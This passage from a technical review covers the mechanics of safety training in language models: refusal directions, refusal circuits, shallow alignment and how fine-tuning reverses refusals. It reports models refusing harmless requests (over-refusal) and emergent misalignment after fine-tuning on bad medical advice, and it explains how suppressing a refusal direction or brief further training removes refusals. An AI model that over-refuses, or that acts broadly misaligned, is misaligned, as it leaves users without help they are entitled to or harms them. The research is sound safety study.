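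After SFT, one component was enough to capture the change in the first ten layers and at the last layer, but more were needed around layer 20. After DPO, the number needed kept rising through the last layer, which Pan and colleagues tentatively attribute to DPO's paired answers. The training method and data therefore seem to affect how concentrated the change is. But this model had already been through safety training, and the disguised requests made it useful to learn about stories and role-play, so the changes from its first safety training may have been different.

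Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of subtraction. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions. A two-dimensional cone contains every direction of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ at least zero,

where b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular directions that each control refusal. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as its dimension grew, but less so in larger models. One possible reason is that larger models have more room: activations have 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

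Perpendicular directions can still affect each other because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that stayed independent through the whole network, and found several.

A model can have several directions that control refusal without needing all of them. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction gave nearly as much control over refusals of harmful requests as five. Different methods also produced different directions that worked about equally well. In newer models, refusal can depend less on one direction. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) found that a single direction accounts for much less of refusal in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters than in smaller ones. Size can't be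 the whole reason, since the Llama model also has 8 billion parameters. The Qwen 3 models also reason before they answer, so their training may matter too.

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of them made models refuse more, and the refusals differed mainly in style. At the strengths in the main comparison, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, so the refusal rates had little room to differ. A few of the models' internal features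 also recurred across the 11 categories, which is better evidence for a common core.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusing because a request is harmful with declining because the model doesn't know the answer. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts to minimize differences in topic and wording. At the layer where the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. They also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common direction, but this follows from the cosine similarity and so adds no evidence. For two directions of length one with cosine c, the projection of each on the line midway between them is √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 even when they are perpendicular.

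A classifier trained to recognize safety refusals was right about 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, so the two kinds of refusal were not interchangeable.

Wang and colleagues found a larger difference when they instructed a model to refuse everything. Even five directions did not reliably control these refusals. But they calculated those directions at the end of finished answers, whereas the directions for harmful requests came from the prompt alone. The end of a finished answer may be a poor place to look for what causes a refusal, so the method could explain some of the difference.

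Refusal of plainly harmful requests is often, but not always, concentrated in one direction in the activations. Other refusals only partly share that direction. A good explanation has to account for why the degree of concentration varies.

### From a repeated first word to a repeated direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes refusal's dependence on one direction to the training data, particularly to refusals that start with the same token. The argument begins at the model's last layer, where we can calculate the effect of a training example exactly.

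Let h be the last-layer activations just before the first output token. Every token k has an output vector w_k, and its logit is w_k · h plus a constant, which we can leave out here. If a training refusal begins with token r, the loss on that token is

−ln p_r = −w_r · h + ln Σ e^(w_k · h).

The gradient of the first term with respect to h is −w_r. The gradient of the second is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Together,

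gradient = −w_r + Σ p_k w_k.

Gradient descent moves toward the target token's vector and away from the average vector of the tokens the model currently expects.

In the burglary example, the base model gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.05 and "Sure" 0.60. Suppose their output vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every other token has the vector (0, 0). A refusal starting with "Sorry" then pushes the activations by

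(1, 0) − (0.05, 0.60) = (0.95, −0.60).

After safety training, when the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.01, the push is (0.05, −0.01), about 22 times shorter than before training. Training establishes the direction early, and the push that created it then nearly disappears.

If every refusal begins with "Sorry", every example pushes toward the same vector. Labunets uses stable rank to describe how concentrated these targets are. Take N refusals and make a table with one row per refusal and one column per token, with a 1 in the column of the token that the refusal starts with and zeros elsewhere. The squared Frobenius norm is the number of ones, which is N. The columns are perpendicular to each other, since no refusal has two first tokens, so the squared spectral norm is just the count of the most common first token. Dividing one by the other gives

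stable rank = N / (largest count) = 1 / (largest token frequency).

If 90% of the refusals open identically, the stable rank is 1/0.9, or 1.11. With four equally common openings, it is 4. The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that use the most common opening, so a dataset in which half the refusals start with "I" and the other half start with 50 different words has a stable rank of 2, the same as one with two equally common openings.

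The openings must also differ in their first token. In Qi and colleagues' test, the Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If its training data had followed the same pattern, the stable rank would have been at most 1.04, because both phrasings start with "I".

The variety in the targets only partly carries over to the gradients, because the model's own prediction is part of every gradient. Suppose a model confidently predicts "I", but the training refusals open with m other tokens in equal shares. Each push is then the target's vector minus the vector for "I", so all the pushes share the second part. If the output vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the stable rank of the pushes is 2m/(m + 1), which is 1.6 for four openings, 1.9 for sixteen, and always below 2. Labunets saw this kind of leveling off in a real model, where the stable rank of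 the last layer's gradients soon stopped rising as openings were added.

Refusal directions usually have their strongest effect in the middle layers, so the pattern also has to persist as the gradients pass back through the network to those layers. Labunets proves that multiplying by a matrix with condition number κ, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, changes the stable rank by at most a factor of κ². This bound is loose in practice, since even a simplified map fitted between two layers had a condition number of about 15, which permits a factor of more than 200. The measured change was much smaller. Across nine sets of openings, the gradients' stable rank was always about twice as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, the last layer by Labunets's numbering.

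### Measurements on a small model

Labunets tested the account on the 1-billion-parameter instruction-following version of OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3. Training changes activations indirectly, by changing the weights. To measure this effect, Labunets made one tiny weight update on the first token of a single answer, recorded how the activations moved, and restored the weights before the next example.

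Updates toward refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, while updates toward compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. This was clearest at layer 7, where the direction strongly influences refusal. The main axis of the updates there had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the alignment is far above chance. It is still only partial, since 0.56 corresponds to an angle of 56 degrees.

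Labunets also measured the stable rank of the refusal activations after subtracting the average activation for harmless requests. It was about 1 to 3 across the datasets, and the activation changes caused by single updates had similar stable ranks. The inverse of the stable rank is the share of the total squared length along the leading direction, so that direction accounted for between about a third and nearly all of the total.

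These results don't show where the direction came from, because the updates started from a model that could already refuse. Once a direction controls refusal, any small update that makes refusal more likely will probably use it. Apart from their average direction, the updates at layer 7 varied more with the set of requests than with whether the target was a refusal.

Labunets used OLMo 2's released checkpoints to apply the subtraction to 60 harmful requests at each stage of training. In the base model, the resulting direction had a negligible effect on refusal, though another method might have found one that worked. A working refusal direction was present after SFT and stayed closely aligned with the final one through DPO and reinforcement learning. Its stable rank changed little, but refusal depended on it more in the later stages than after SFT.

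Later training therefore did not replace the direction with a more distributed mechanism in this model. But, as with Olmo 3, the stages differ in more than length, so we can't infer from them what more SFT would have done. We also can't tell from a single checkpoint at the end of SFT whether the direction appeared in the first hundred steps or the last hundred.

### Changing the openings

If repeated openings cause the concentration, varying them should reduce it. Labunets first looked for this effect without training. When the recorded refusals to a group of 80 harmful requests began in more varied ways, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and refusal depended somewhat less on one direction. But all groups used the same model, and the groups with more varied refusals may also have had more varied requests, which could explain the result.

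A fine-tuning experiment avoided this problem by keeping the requests fixed. Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry requests that it did not already refuse. In separate runs, the refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens in nearly equal shares. By the formula above, the stable ranks of these targets were 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. The last two are lower than the number of first tokens because 40 doesn't divide evenly by 12 or 16. From each run, Labunets took the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the requests.

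With more openings, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and refusal depended less on a single direction. Since the requests, objective and starting model were the same and the refusal rates were similar, this result favors repetitive data as the explanation.

However, the runs took different numbers of training steps to reach a refusal rate of 60%, so some of the effect could come from longer training. Labunets partly addressed this by following the runs with 8 and 16 openings over time. The largest drop in refusal rate from suppressing the main direction, at any point in each run, was 0.55 with 8 openings and 0.375 with 16, so the choice of checkpoint doesn't explain the difference. The difference is small, though, and amounts to seven requests if the rates come from the 40 training requests, as they appear to.

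The starting model also complicates the result because it had already learned to refuse harmful requests, usually with the same first word. Training on one familiar opening could reuse the existing direction, while training on 16 openings would include some that the model had rarely used. Repeating the experiment from the base model, with harmful requests, would show whether varied openings also prevent a dominant direction from forming.

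The content of the refusals used in training affects the model's behavior as well as the geometry of its activations. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that models trained on explanations without a statement of refusal refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on the usual refusals. This held at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples, so adding more of the usual refusals did not remove the difference.

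### Whether time matters too

In the two runs that Labunets followed, refusal depended most on one direction during a narrow window of steps. This dependence peaked at about the time the refusal rate first reached its maximum, and then declined. The data and objective stayed the same, so the repetition of openings can't explain the decline by itself. Of the results on refusal directions, this one most resembles the speed hypothesis's prediction that training first finds a concentrated solution and later a more distributed one.

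But refusal can also become less dependent on the main direction without the model learning a new solution. Suppose the log-odds of refusing start at −2, training adds s to them, and 80% of s always comes through the main direction.

| Total added by training (s) | Refusal rate | Refusal rate without the main direction | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 27% | 68 points |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 88% | 12 points |

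The measured dependence falls from 68 points to 12 even though the main direction's share stays at 80%, because the other directions have become strong enough to produce a refusal without it. The model may also have started to refuse harmless requests, since the fine-tuning data contained only refusals. The average for harmless requests would then include refusals too, and the subtraction would no longer isolate what makes the model refuse.

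Measuring the stable rank at each step would help to separate these possibilities. It should rise if refusal is really spreading to new directions, but it would hardly change in the table's example, where every contribution grows in proportion. Training can apparently add refusal directions without losing earlier ones, at least when it is designed to. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that kept refusal directions from different stages of training active in the final model.

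Repetition and speed are also hard to separate as explanations, because repetition partly determines which solution is learned fastest. When 90 of 100 refusals start with "I", training pushes toward that token's vector 90 times for every 10 pushes toward all the others combined. A direction that helps with most of the examples gets most of the early training signal, so the model learns it first. Both explanations therefore give the same reason why one direction dominates early on, but they make different predictions about whether further training on the same 100 refusals would ever change that.

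More refusal directions would not necessarily make the safety training less shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense. Labunets's analysis covers only the first output token. A model could have 16 ways to begin a refusal, each with its own direction, and still not tend to stop once it has begun a harmful answer.

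## What happens when safety training runs longer

Hardly anyone has tested the speed hypothesis directly by running the same safety training on the same data for much longer. But several groups have followed safety training step by step or greatly increased the number of examples, and their results narrow down the possible effects of a longer run.

### How short safety training is

The Olmo 3 recipe pretrains the 7-billion-parameter model for more than 1.4 million steps of about 4 million tokens each. For the reasoning version, safety data make up 4% of the SFT examples (89,642 of 2.27 million) and 6% of the preference pairs (11,881 of 200,000). Training goes through the SFT data twice and the DPO data once.

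Ettinger and colleagues also published enough about the 32-billion-parameter model to compare the computing time of its training stages. The main pretraining stage used about 40,700 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one GPU running for a day), and a single SFT run used 384. If the safety examples used computing time in proportion to their number, they took about 15 GPU-days, or roughly one part in 2,800 of pretraining. The real share is probably smaller, because the run also included worked solutions to mathematics problems, which tend to be long.

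Longer reinforcement learning has increased post-training compute relative to pretraining, but the added training doesn't target safety. The first reinforcement learning run for the 32-billion-parameter model took about five days on 224 GPUs. The team later continued it for another 21 days, from 750 steps to 2,300, and performance still hadn't leveled off. This raised the GPU time spent on reinforcement learning from about 3% of that used in the main pretraining stage to about 14%. The prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category, so safety examples are now a smaller part of post-training than before.

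The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model still became somewhat safer at each stage, with a safety score of 65.8 after SFT, 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after reinforcement learning. A later checkpoint can therefore be safer for reasons other than more safety training. Adding harmful requests to the last stage might have little effect, because the recipe discards any group of answers that all earn the same reward, and a model that consistently refuses would produce such groups. This stage also has no KL penalty, so a KL penalty can't explain why the model stays close to its starting point there.

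*WildTrace* (2026), by an outside team, re-ran each post-training stage of the 7-billion-parameter instruction-following version, with two passes of SFT, one of DPO and 450 steps of reinforcement learning. With four weight updates per step and a learning rate of 0.000001, Adam would move each weight by at most about 0.0018 during the reinforcement learning.

Developers decide how long to fine-tune without checking how deep the safety behavior has become. Ettinger and colleagues limited SFT to two passes over the data to avoid overfitting, and found that DPO works best if it stops early. They selected checkpoints with a set of tests in which safety is one score among 17. If there is a solution that is learned more slowly, developers could easily miss it with this procedure.

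### Following a refusal circuit through training

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the beginnings of refusal in base models and followed them through SFT. They searched for refusal circuits, which are small sets of MLP neurons that can produce refusals while the other MLP neurons are off. To find them, they gave every MLP neuron a switch and trained only the switches, not the weights. The training objective was for the selected neurons to produce refusals and the remaining ones not to, with a penalty to keep the selection small. The attention layers stayed intact, so a circuit is only part of the refusal mechanism.

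On a small test of about 50 harmful requests, Llama-3-8B refused 48%, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. Some of the Mistral results come from its instruction-tuned version, which isn't a base model. The circuits contained less than 1% of each model and refused every request.

This supports the idea that pretraining already supplies what a model needs to refuse, but less strongly than it would seem from the 100% rate. The test had only harmful requests, so a stripped-down network that refused everything would also score 100%. The switches also had to be trained. In one set of experiments this took just 50 updates, which is good evidence that a model can quickly assemble a refusal from pretrained parts, but doesn't show that the base model was already using those parts together.

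Disabling the circuit removed nearly all refusals on a second test. But refusal in these models is easy to disturb, and disabling the same number of random neurons also lowered Qwen's refusal rate, from 61% to 23%.

To see how the circuit changed, Yu and colleagues trained the Llama base model to refuse and repeated the search at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the previous checkpoint's circuit. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The overlap between neighboring checkpoints fell from 98% at the start to 78% after 20 checkpoints. But when they ran independent searches on a single checkpoint, they found circuits that overlapped by only 26%.

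So the search can find quite different circuits in the same model, and a change in the circuit doesn't necessarily mean the model has changed. Yu and colleagues attribute the 26% to redundancy, with several circuits each able to produce a refusal. Searches that stopped before converging would also find different circuits, and 50 updates is not many. In either case, much of the high overlap between neighboring checkpoints probably comes from starting each search at the circuit found for the previous checkpoint.

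The drift looks at least partly like noise. If the overlap between successive circuits fell evenly from 98% to 78%, and each search replaced neurons at random with none ever returning, the last circuit would overlap with the base model's by about 15%. Yu and colleagues report about 60% for circuits after several training steps. If that also holds for the last checkpoints, either many neurons dropped out and came back, or a stable core remained while the rest kept changing. The circuits also changed faster as training went on, which is odd because the training signal normally weakens. Perhaps a model that refuses more reliably has more circuits that can do the job, so the search could find a different one each time.

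As a control, Yu and colleagues could repeat the search 20 times on one unchanged checkpoint, starting each time from the last result, to see how much the circuit drifts. Without that, the gradual change is weak evidence against a sudden switch to a new mechanism, because a search that starts from the old circuit may keep it even after the model has come to rely on another. The tracking also covers only the early part of training.

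Yu and colleagues also tried updating only the neurons in the base model's circuit. This cut the share of HarmBench requests that Llama answered harmfully from about 50% to 5.5%, averaged over four runs. Updating the same number of random neurons cut it to 20.3%, a drop about two thirds as large. A model can apparently learn to refuse through changes to almost any small part of its weights.

The refusals learned in the circuit were also narrow. On harmful requests that resemble harmless ones, restricted fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful answers only from 64.5% to 62%, while unrestricted fine-tuning reduced it to 50.5%. But the unrestricted model also refused 18.8% of the harmless requests on the same test, while the restricted model refused 1.6%.

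### Refusing too much, then learning to discriminate

Over-refusal offers some evidence that safety training goes through stages. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they tracked the total probability of a fixed set of refusals for three sample requests. For a harmless request to describe how a hurricane forms, this probability reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training, although the model's general abilities held up.

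We would expect something like this from the fastest available solution. If the safe replies are all refusals, they make up 1,000 of the 21,000 examples, so a model that ignores the request does best by refusing 4.8% of the time. Its average loss on the choice between refusing and answering is then 0.19. Recognizing harmful requests perfectly would remove this loss, so training has plenty of loss left to drive it toward a better solution. But if the first refusal token settles the rest of the answer, there may be almost no loss left to drive training toward a deeper solution.

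One request in one small model is weak evidence that a slower-learned solution replaced a fast-learned one. Even if it did, the slower-learned solution only makes the model better at choosing which requests to refuse, and doesn't help once the model has started a harmful answer.

The models also didn't learn to discriminate very well between harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. As training continued, they refused more of both. The two larger models ended up refusing over 90% of the harmful requests and over 20% of the lookalikes. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the kernel between harmful requests and their lookalikes, which was high from the beginning and stayed fairly stable throughout training, so updates on one carried over to the other.

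A stable kernel suggests fixed features, so this is the most direct evidence so far against a late transition, but it is incomplete. Lu and colleagues calculated the kernel only for the first output token, on 25 requests of each kind. They also divided each value by a request's kernel with itself, which hides changes in overall scale. They did not test partly written harmful answers, where any deeper behavior would have to appear.

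### Ten passes through the same data

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, came closest to the experiment needed to test the speed hypothesis. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B for ten epochs, or passes through the data, with several methods. After each epoch, they also measured how often Gemma continued a harmful answer that had already begun.

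Most of the improvement came in the first epoch, and the other nine added little. The data included examples of recovering from a bad beginning, so models seem to learn this behavior quickly when they are trained on it directly. If they learn it slowly in ordinary safety training, a weak training signal is a better explanation than the difficulty of the behavior.

This argument calls for caution for two reasons. First, the models had probably been through safety training before, since Gemma already refused 42% of harmless requests on XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Any slow learning could have happened during that earlier training. Second, refusing after a short harmful opening may be just another quickly learned habit. If so, it would be weak evidence of how long models take to learn to recognize harm at any point in an answer.

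Extra epochs had one benefit in Zhao and colleagues' runs. Over-refusal tended to fall with longer training, and the best combination of low over-refusal and reliable recovery usually came at the end. Lu and colleagues found that over-refusal rose with training, but they started from base models, which can refuse very few harmless requests. Yu and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B refuse only 0.8% and 5.2% of the harmless requests on XSTest. Over-refusal may rise while a model learns to refuse, then fall as it learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Neither Lu's team nor Zhao's followed one model through both phases, and their data also differed. Ordinary harmless examples had 80% of the weight in Zhao and colleagues' loss, so training steadily pushed the model to stop refusing them.

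General ability dropped in the first epoch and then recovered, probably because of those same harmless examples. But with DPO it fell again as training went on, so more steps can evidently keep changing a model without making it much safer. In the final comparison, Gemma's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, was 53.6% before training, 51.3% after SFT and 47.8% after DPO.

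How far into the answer the predictions changed depended heavily on the training method. SFT with recovery examples changed them fairly evenly across the answer. DPO and NPO (negative preference optimization), which trains a model only to make harmful answers less likely, mainly changed the first few tokens. Llama continued 54.7% of the harmful beginnings before training, 7.1% after SFT and 21.0% after DPO.

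Zhao and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to its fading training signal, which can leave the safe answer unlikely even when its margin over the harmful one is wide. After a harmful opening, DPO made the safe answer less likely than it had been in the original model. Longer training might not fix this. But the comparison by token position covers trained models, not each epoch, so it doesn't show whether DPO's changes were slowly reaching later tokens.

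### A hundred thousand examples

The work on grokking showed that adding new examples to a dataset can change which solution is more efficient, and therefore which one training would eventually reach. Repeated passes over the same examples can't change this.

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) took four chat models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families that had already had safety training and gave them further DPO on harmful requests, many of them disguised. They varied the amount of training data and tested the models on topics and disguises that it did not contain.

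Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, although the smallest Qwen model kept improving steadily after that. The 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on those examples for 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.0000001. If the optimizer was Adam, each weight could move by about 0.000025 at most. For a weight of 0.01, that is a change of 0.25%, which rounding to BF16 would erase.

The researchers then trained two of the models on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. After 50,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35% of the harmless requests on one test and 70% on a harder one. Its answers to open-ended questions also got worse by an automatic measure, while its multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen refused barely more than before, even after 100,000 examples, but its scores on a set of general benchmarks fell by about 10%.

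More safety training seems to have strengthened the same solution in Llama. In the main dataset, every preferred answer was a safe reply to a harmful request, so nothing in the data discouraged the model from refusing harmless requests too. That may be why over-refusal rose here but fell in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. However, nobody measured whether the models also became better at stopping partway through a harmful answer. The larger datasets also drew on additional sources, so the type of data changed along with the amount.

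Within the original dataset, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that the number of examples mattered more than the variety of topics and disguises. This doesn't necessarily count against repetitive data as an explanation for shallow training, because they varied the requests while the refusals stayed much alike. In Labunets's experiment, variety in the refusals made a difference.

### What else changed with the length

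These studies are hard to combine because a longer run often differs from a shorter one in other ways too.

| Evidence | More steps | New data | New objective | Tracks recovery from a bad start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | No | Only between runs | Yes |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
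| Olmo 3, stage by stage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The training objective itself can change how refusal works. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse with SFT, with SFT on written safety reasoning, and with ORPO, a preference method. The method affected how the models computed refusals, beyond any effect of the data. Training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of computation in all three models. If refusal works differently after DPO than after SFT, the difference may therefore come entirely from the new objective rather than the extra training steps.

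None of the studies in the table reports a late transition, where the model switches to a different mechanism long after its training loss has become low and then recovers better when a response begins badly. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, the model improved a lot early on and very little after that.

Ten epochs is short compared with training on the toy tasks. In the two-path example with a product of weights, the slower path took more than 100 times as long to catch up as the faster path took to fit the data. Zhao and colleagues' results therefore don't rule out a transition after hundreds of epochs, but they make it unlikely that training two or three times as long would be enough. Their results also come from data with recovery examples, and there is no equivalent curve for ordinary refusals alone.

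### Testing which solution training prefers

Researchers can build a slow solution deliberately, rather than wait for it to form, and then see whether training keeps it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) did this for emergent misalignment in *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on harmful examples from one field makes a model behave badly in others. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

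The researchers wanted to know why the model didn't learn to give bad advice only about medicine. To produce this narrow solution, they added a KL penalty for changing the model's answers in other fields. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. They could then compare the narrow and general solutions on the same medical training data.

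Efficiency was measured by multiplying each learned update by a range of factors and recording the loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller update. Training that penalizes large updates should therefore favor it.

For stability, they mixed noise into the update:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where x is the original update and y is noise perpendicular to it. If y is as long as x, the total length stays the same. At ε = 0.6, for example, the mixture contains 0.8 times the original update and 0.6 times the noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every level of noise.

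The most telling test removed the KL penalty from the narrow model and continued training. The model returned to the general solution even though it had already learned the medical task. The loss evidently decreases toward the general solution, which efficiency alone wouldn't establish.

In the discussion below the post, one of the authors suggested why the general solution might have the lower loss. A narrow model has to check whether a question is medical, and an occasional failed check adds a lot to the loss. Suppose the general model gives each training answer a probability of 0.60, for a loss of 0.51. The narrow model gives 0.70 when its check works, but 0.001 in the 5% of cases where it fails. Its average probability is higher, at 0.67, but so is its average loss, at 0.68. Another commenter objected that models should have no trouble recognizing a medical question, and the author acknowledged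 that the reason is still unknown. The same arithmetic would apply to over-refusal when the training data contain only harmful requests, because a model that refuses everything doesn't have to check whether a request is harmful.

Repeating a few examples led to a different solution from training on many. Turner and colleagues could get a narrow solution by training for many epochs on about four unique examples with a rank-1 update, or on 15 to 25 with rank 32. Extra epochs and extra examples had different effects, which is a good reason to vary them separately in safety experiments too.

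Nobody seems to have published these tests for refusal yet, but they would be easy to adapt. Researchers could train one model on ordinary refusals and another on the same refusals plus recovery examples, then compare their losses on the ordinary refusals at different update sizes. They could then continue training the second model on the ordinary refusals alone. If it gradually lost the ability to recover, ordinary training would favor the shallow solution, and running it longer wouldn't help. If it kept the ability, researchers would need the loss comparison to tell whether ordinary training favors the deeper solution or favors neither.

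The effect of longer safety training could depend on whether the training includes a KL penalty. In Turner and colleagues' experiment, training reached the general solution without the penalty and the narrow one with it. The general solution needed a smaller weight update but had about twice the KL divergence from the original model, even on medical questions. A deeper kind of refusal could likewise need only a small weight update but change the outputs more, in which case SFT would keep it and RLHF with a KL penalty would not.

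Enlarging a fine-tuning update might also reveal a solution that training has only begun to learn. Some of the models that Turner and colleagues trained with a weaker KL penalty seemed perfectly narrow, but became generally misaligned when the researchers enlarged the update. One could run the same test on an ordinary safety update. If enlarging it made a model better at recovering from a bad beginning, without also making it refuse harmless requests, that would be a sign that training had begun to learn a deeper solution and stopped too soon.

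## How later training undoes safety training, and how quickly it returns

Brief further training can remove most of a model's refusals, sometimes even when the new data contain nothing harmful. This shows that safety training left the ability to give harmful answers largely intact, since a short run could hardly rebuild it from nothing. But it doesn't establish the speed hypothesis, because losing refusals quickly doesn't imply that they were learned quickly and left unfinished. A finished change can disappear quickly too.

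### Why unlearning can be faster than learning

Suppose we can describe a model's safety with one number, z, the log-odds that it refuses a harmful request. Training on refusals raises z at a rate equal to the model's current probability of complying, 1/(1 + e^z), and training on compliant answers lowers z at a rate equal to its current probability of refusing, 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Raising the refusal rate from 5% (z = −3) to 99.3% (z = 5) takes 156 units of time, 130 of which are spent going from 95% to 99.3%. The opposite training lowers the rate to 50% in 6 units and to 5% in 28 in total. This model has no slow solution for training to miss and no memory of pretraining. It loses refusals quickly only because contrary examples affect a confident model most, as in the earlier "Sure" example.

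The example assumes that the new data directly train the model not to refuse. Ordinary instruction data may do this to some extent, because nearly all the answers comply with the request, and training on one request also affects how the model responds to others.

### Elasticity and the size of the pretraining data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes fast reversal to the large amount of pretraining data. It treats a language model as a text compressor. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so a token takes 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. Lowering the training loss therefore shortens the code.

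A model that compresses several datasets together has to compromise between them, and larger datasets count for more. Ji and colleagues consider a huge pretraining set, a much smaller alignment set, and a still smaller set that stands for later fine-tuning. They prove that as the third set grows, compression changes faster on the alignment set than on the pretraining set, by a factor of roughly the ratio of their sizes. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

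pretraining size × change in KL on pretraining data ≈ alignment size × change in KL on alignment data.

Olmo 3 was trained on about 130 times as many tokens in pretraining as in post-training. At that ratio, fine-tuning that moved the model 0.001 further from the pretraining distribution would move it 0.13 further from the post-training distribution.

The theorem describes a model that fits all the data at once, whereas real training happens in stages. Suppose the pretraining data contained a million harmful requests, 5% of them followed by refusals, and safety training added 10,000 more, all followed by refusals. A model fitted to the pooled data would refuse only 5.9% of harmful requests. Real safety training produces a much higher refusal rate because the model is no longer training on the pretraining data. Pretraining text may contain few requests in chat format, but in that case the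 total size of the pretraining data isn't the quantity that matters.

In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT and trained them on each other's answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in one the difference was only 0.0002. They conclude that moving back toward the base model is easier than moving away from it. But the loss would also be lower if the earlier checkpoints simply wrote more predictable text.

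In a second, more informative experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive movie reviews or safe conversation, then on fewer examples of negative reviews or unsafe conversation. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples began the second stage with higher scores for positivity or safety, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline slowed after the initial fall.

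The one-number model also predicts a fast fall that then slows, but it can't explain why the models ended in the opposite order. A model that starts at a higher z has to pass through every lower value as it falls, so it should never drop below one that started lower. Longer training must have changed something besides z. Elasticity doesn't obviously explain the crossing either, because a model returning to its pretraining distribution should slow down as it gets close.

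The reversal was also faster at first in larger Qwen models, and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). The TinyLlama result is the most direct evidence that the amount of pretraining matters. However, the later checkpoints may just learn any new task faster, and training them on an unrelated task would have helped test this. If the amount of data matters, the effects of safety data added during pretraining should be much harder to undo.

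*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea of elasticity to individual training examples. The examples that contribute most to the reversal are those whose answers differ most from the aligned model's predictions. We would expect the same result if the new data opposed the old behavior and the model had no particular tendency to return to its pretrained behavior.

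### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive reversal from the training updates themselves. Their alignment score S is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, averaged over prompts. The derivation is simplest when an answer is a single token. Let a be the model's distribution over tokens when its answer is aligned, and n its distribution when it is not. The overall distribution is then

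π = S a + (1 − S) n.

If the training data have the distribution p, one SFT step at learning rate η changes the logits by η(p − π). This assumes an identity kernel, meaning that training on one token's logit leaves the others alone. Probability moves between the two groups only if their logits change by different amounts, so

ΔS = S(1 − S) × (a − n) · (change in logits).

Substituting the change in logits gives

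ΔS = η S(1 − S) × [(a − n) · p − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σnᵢ²].

The first term in the brackets is the driving force, which depends on the training data. The other two make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current distribution. Σaᵢ² measures how narrow the aligned answers are. It is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 0.25 if four openings are equally common.

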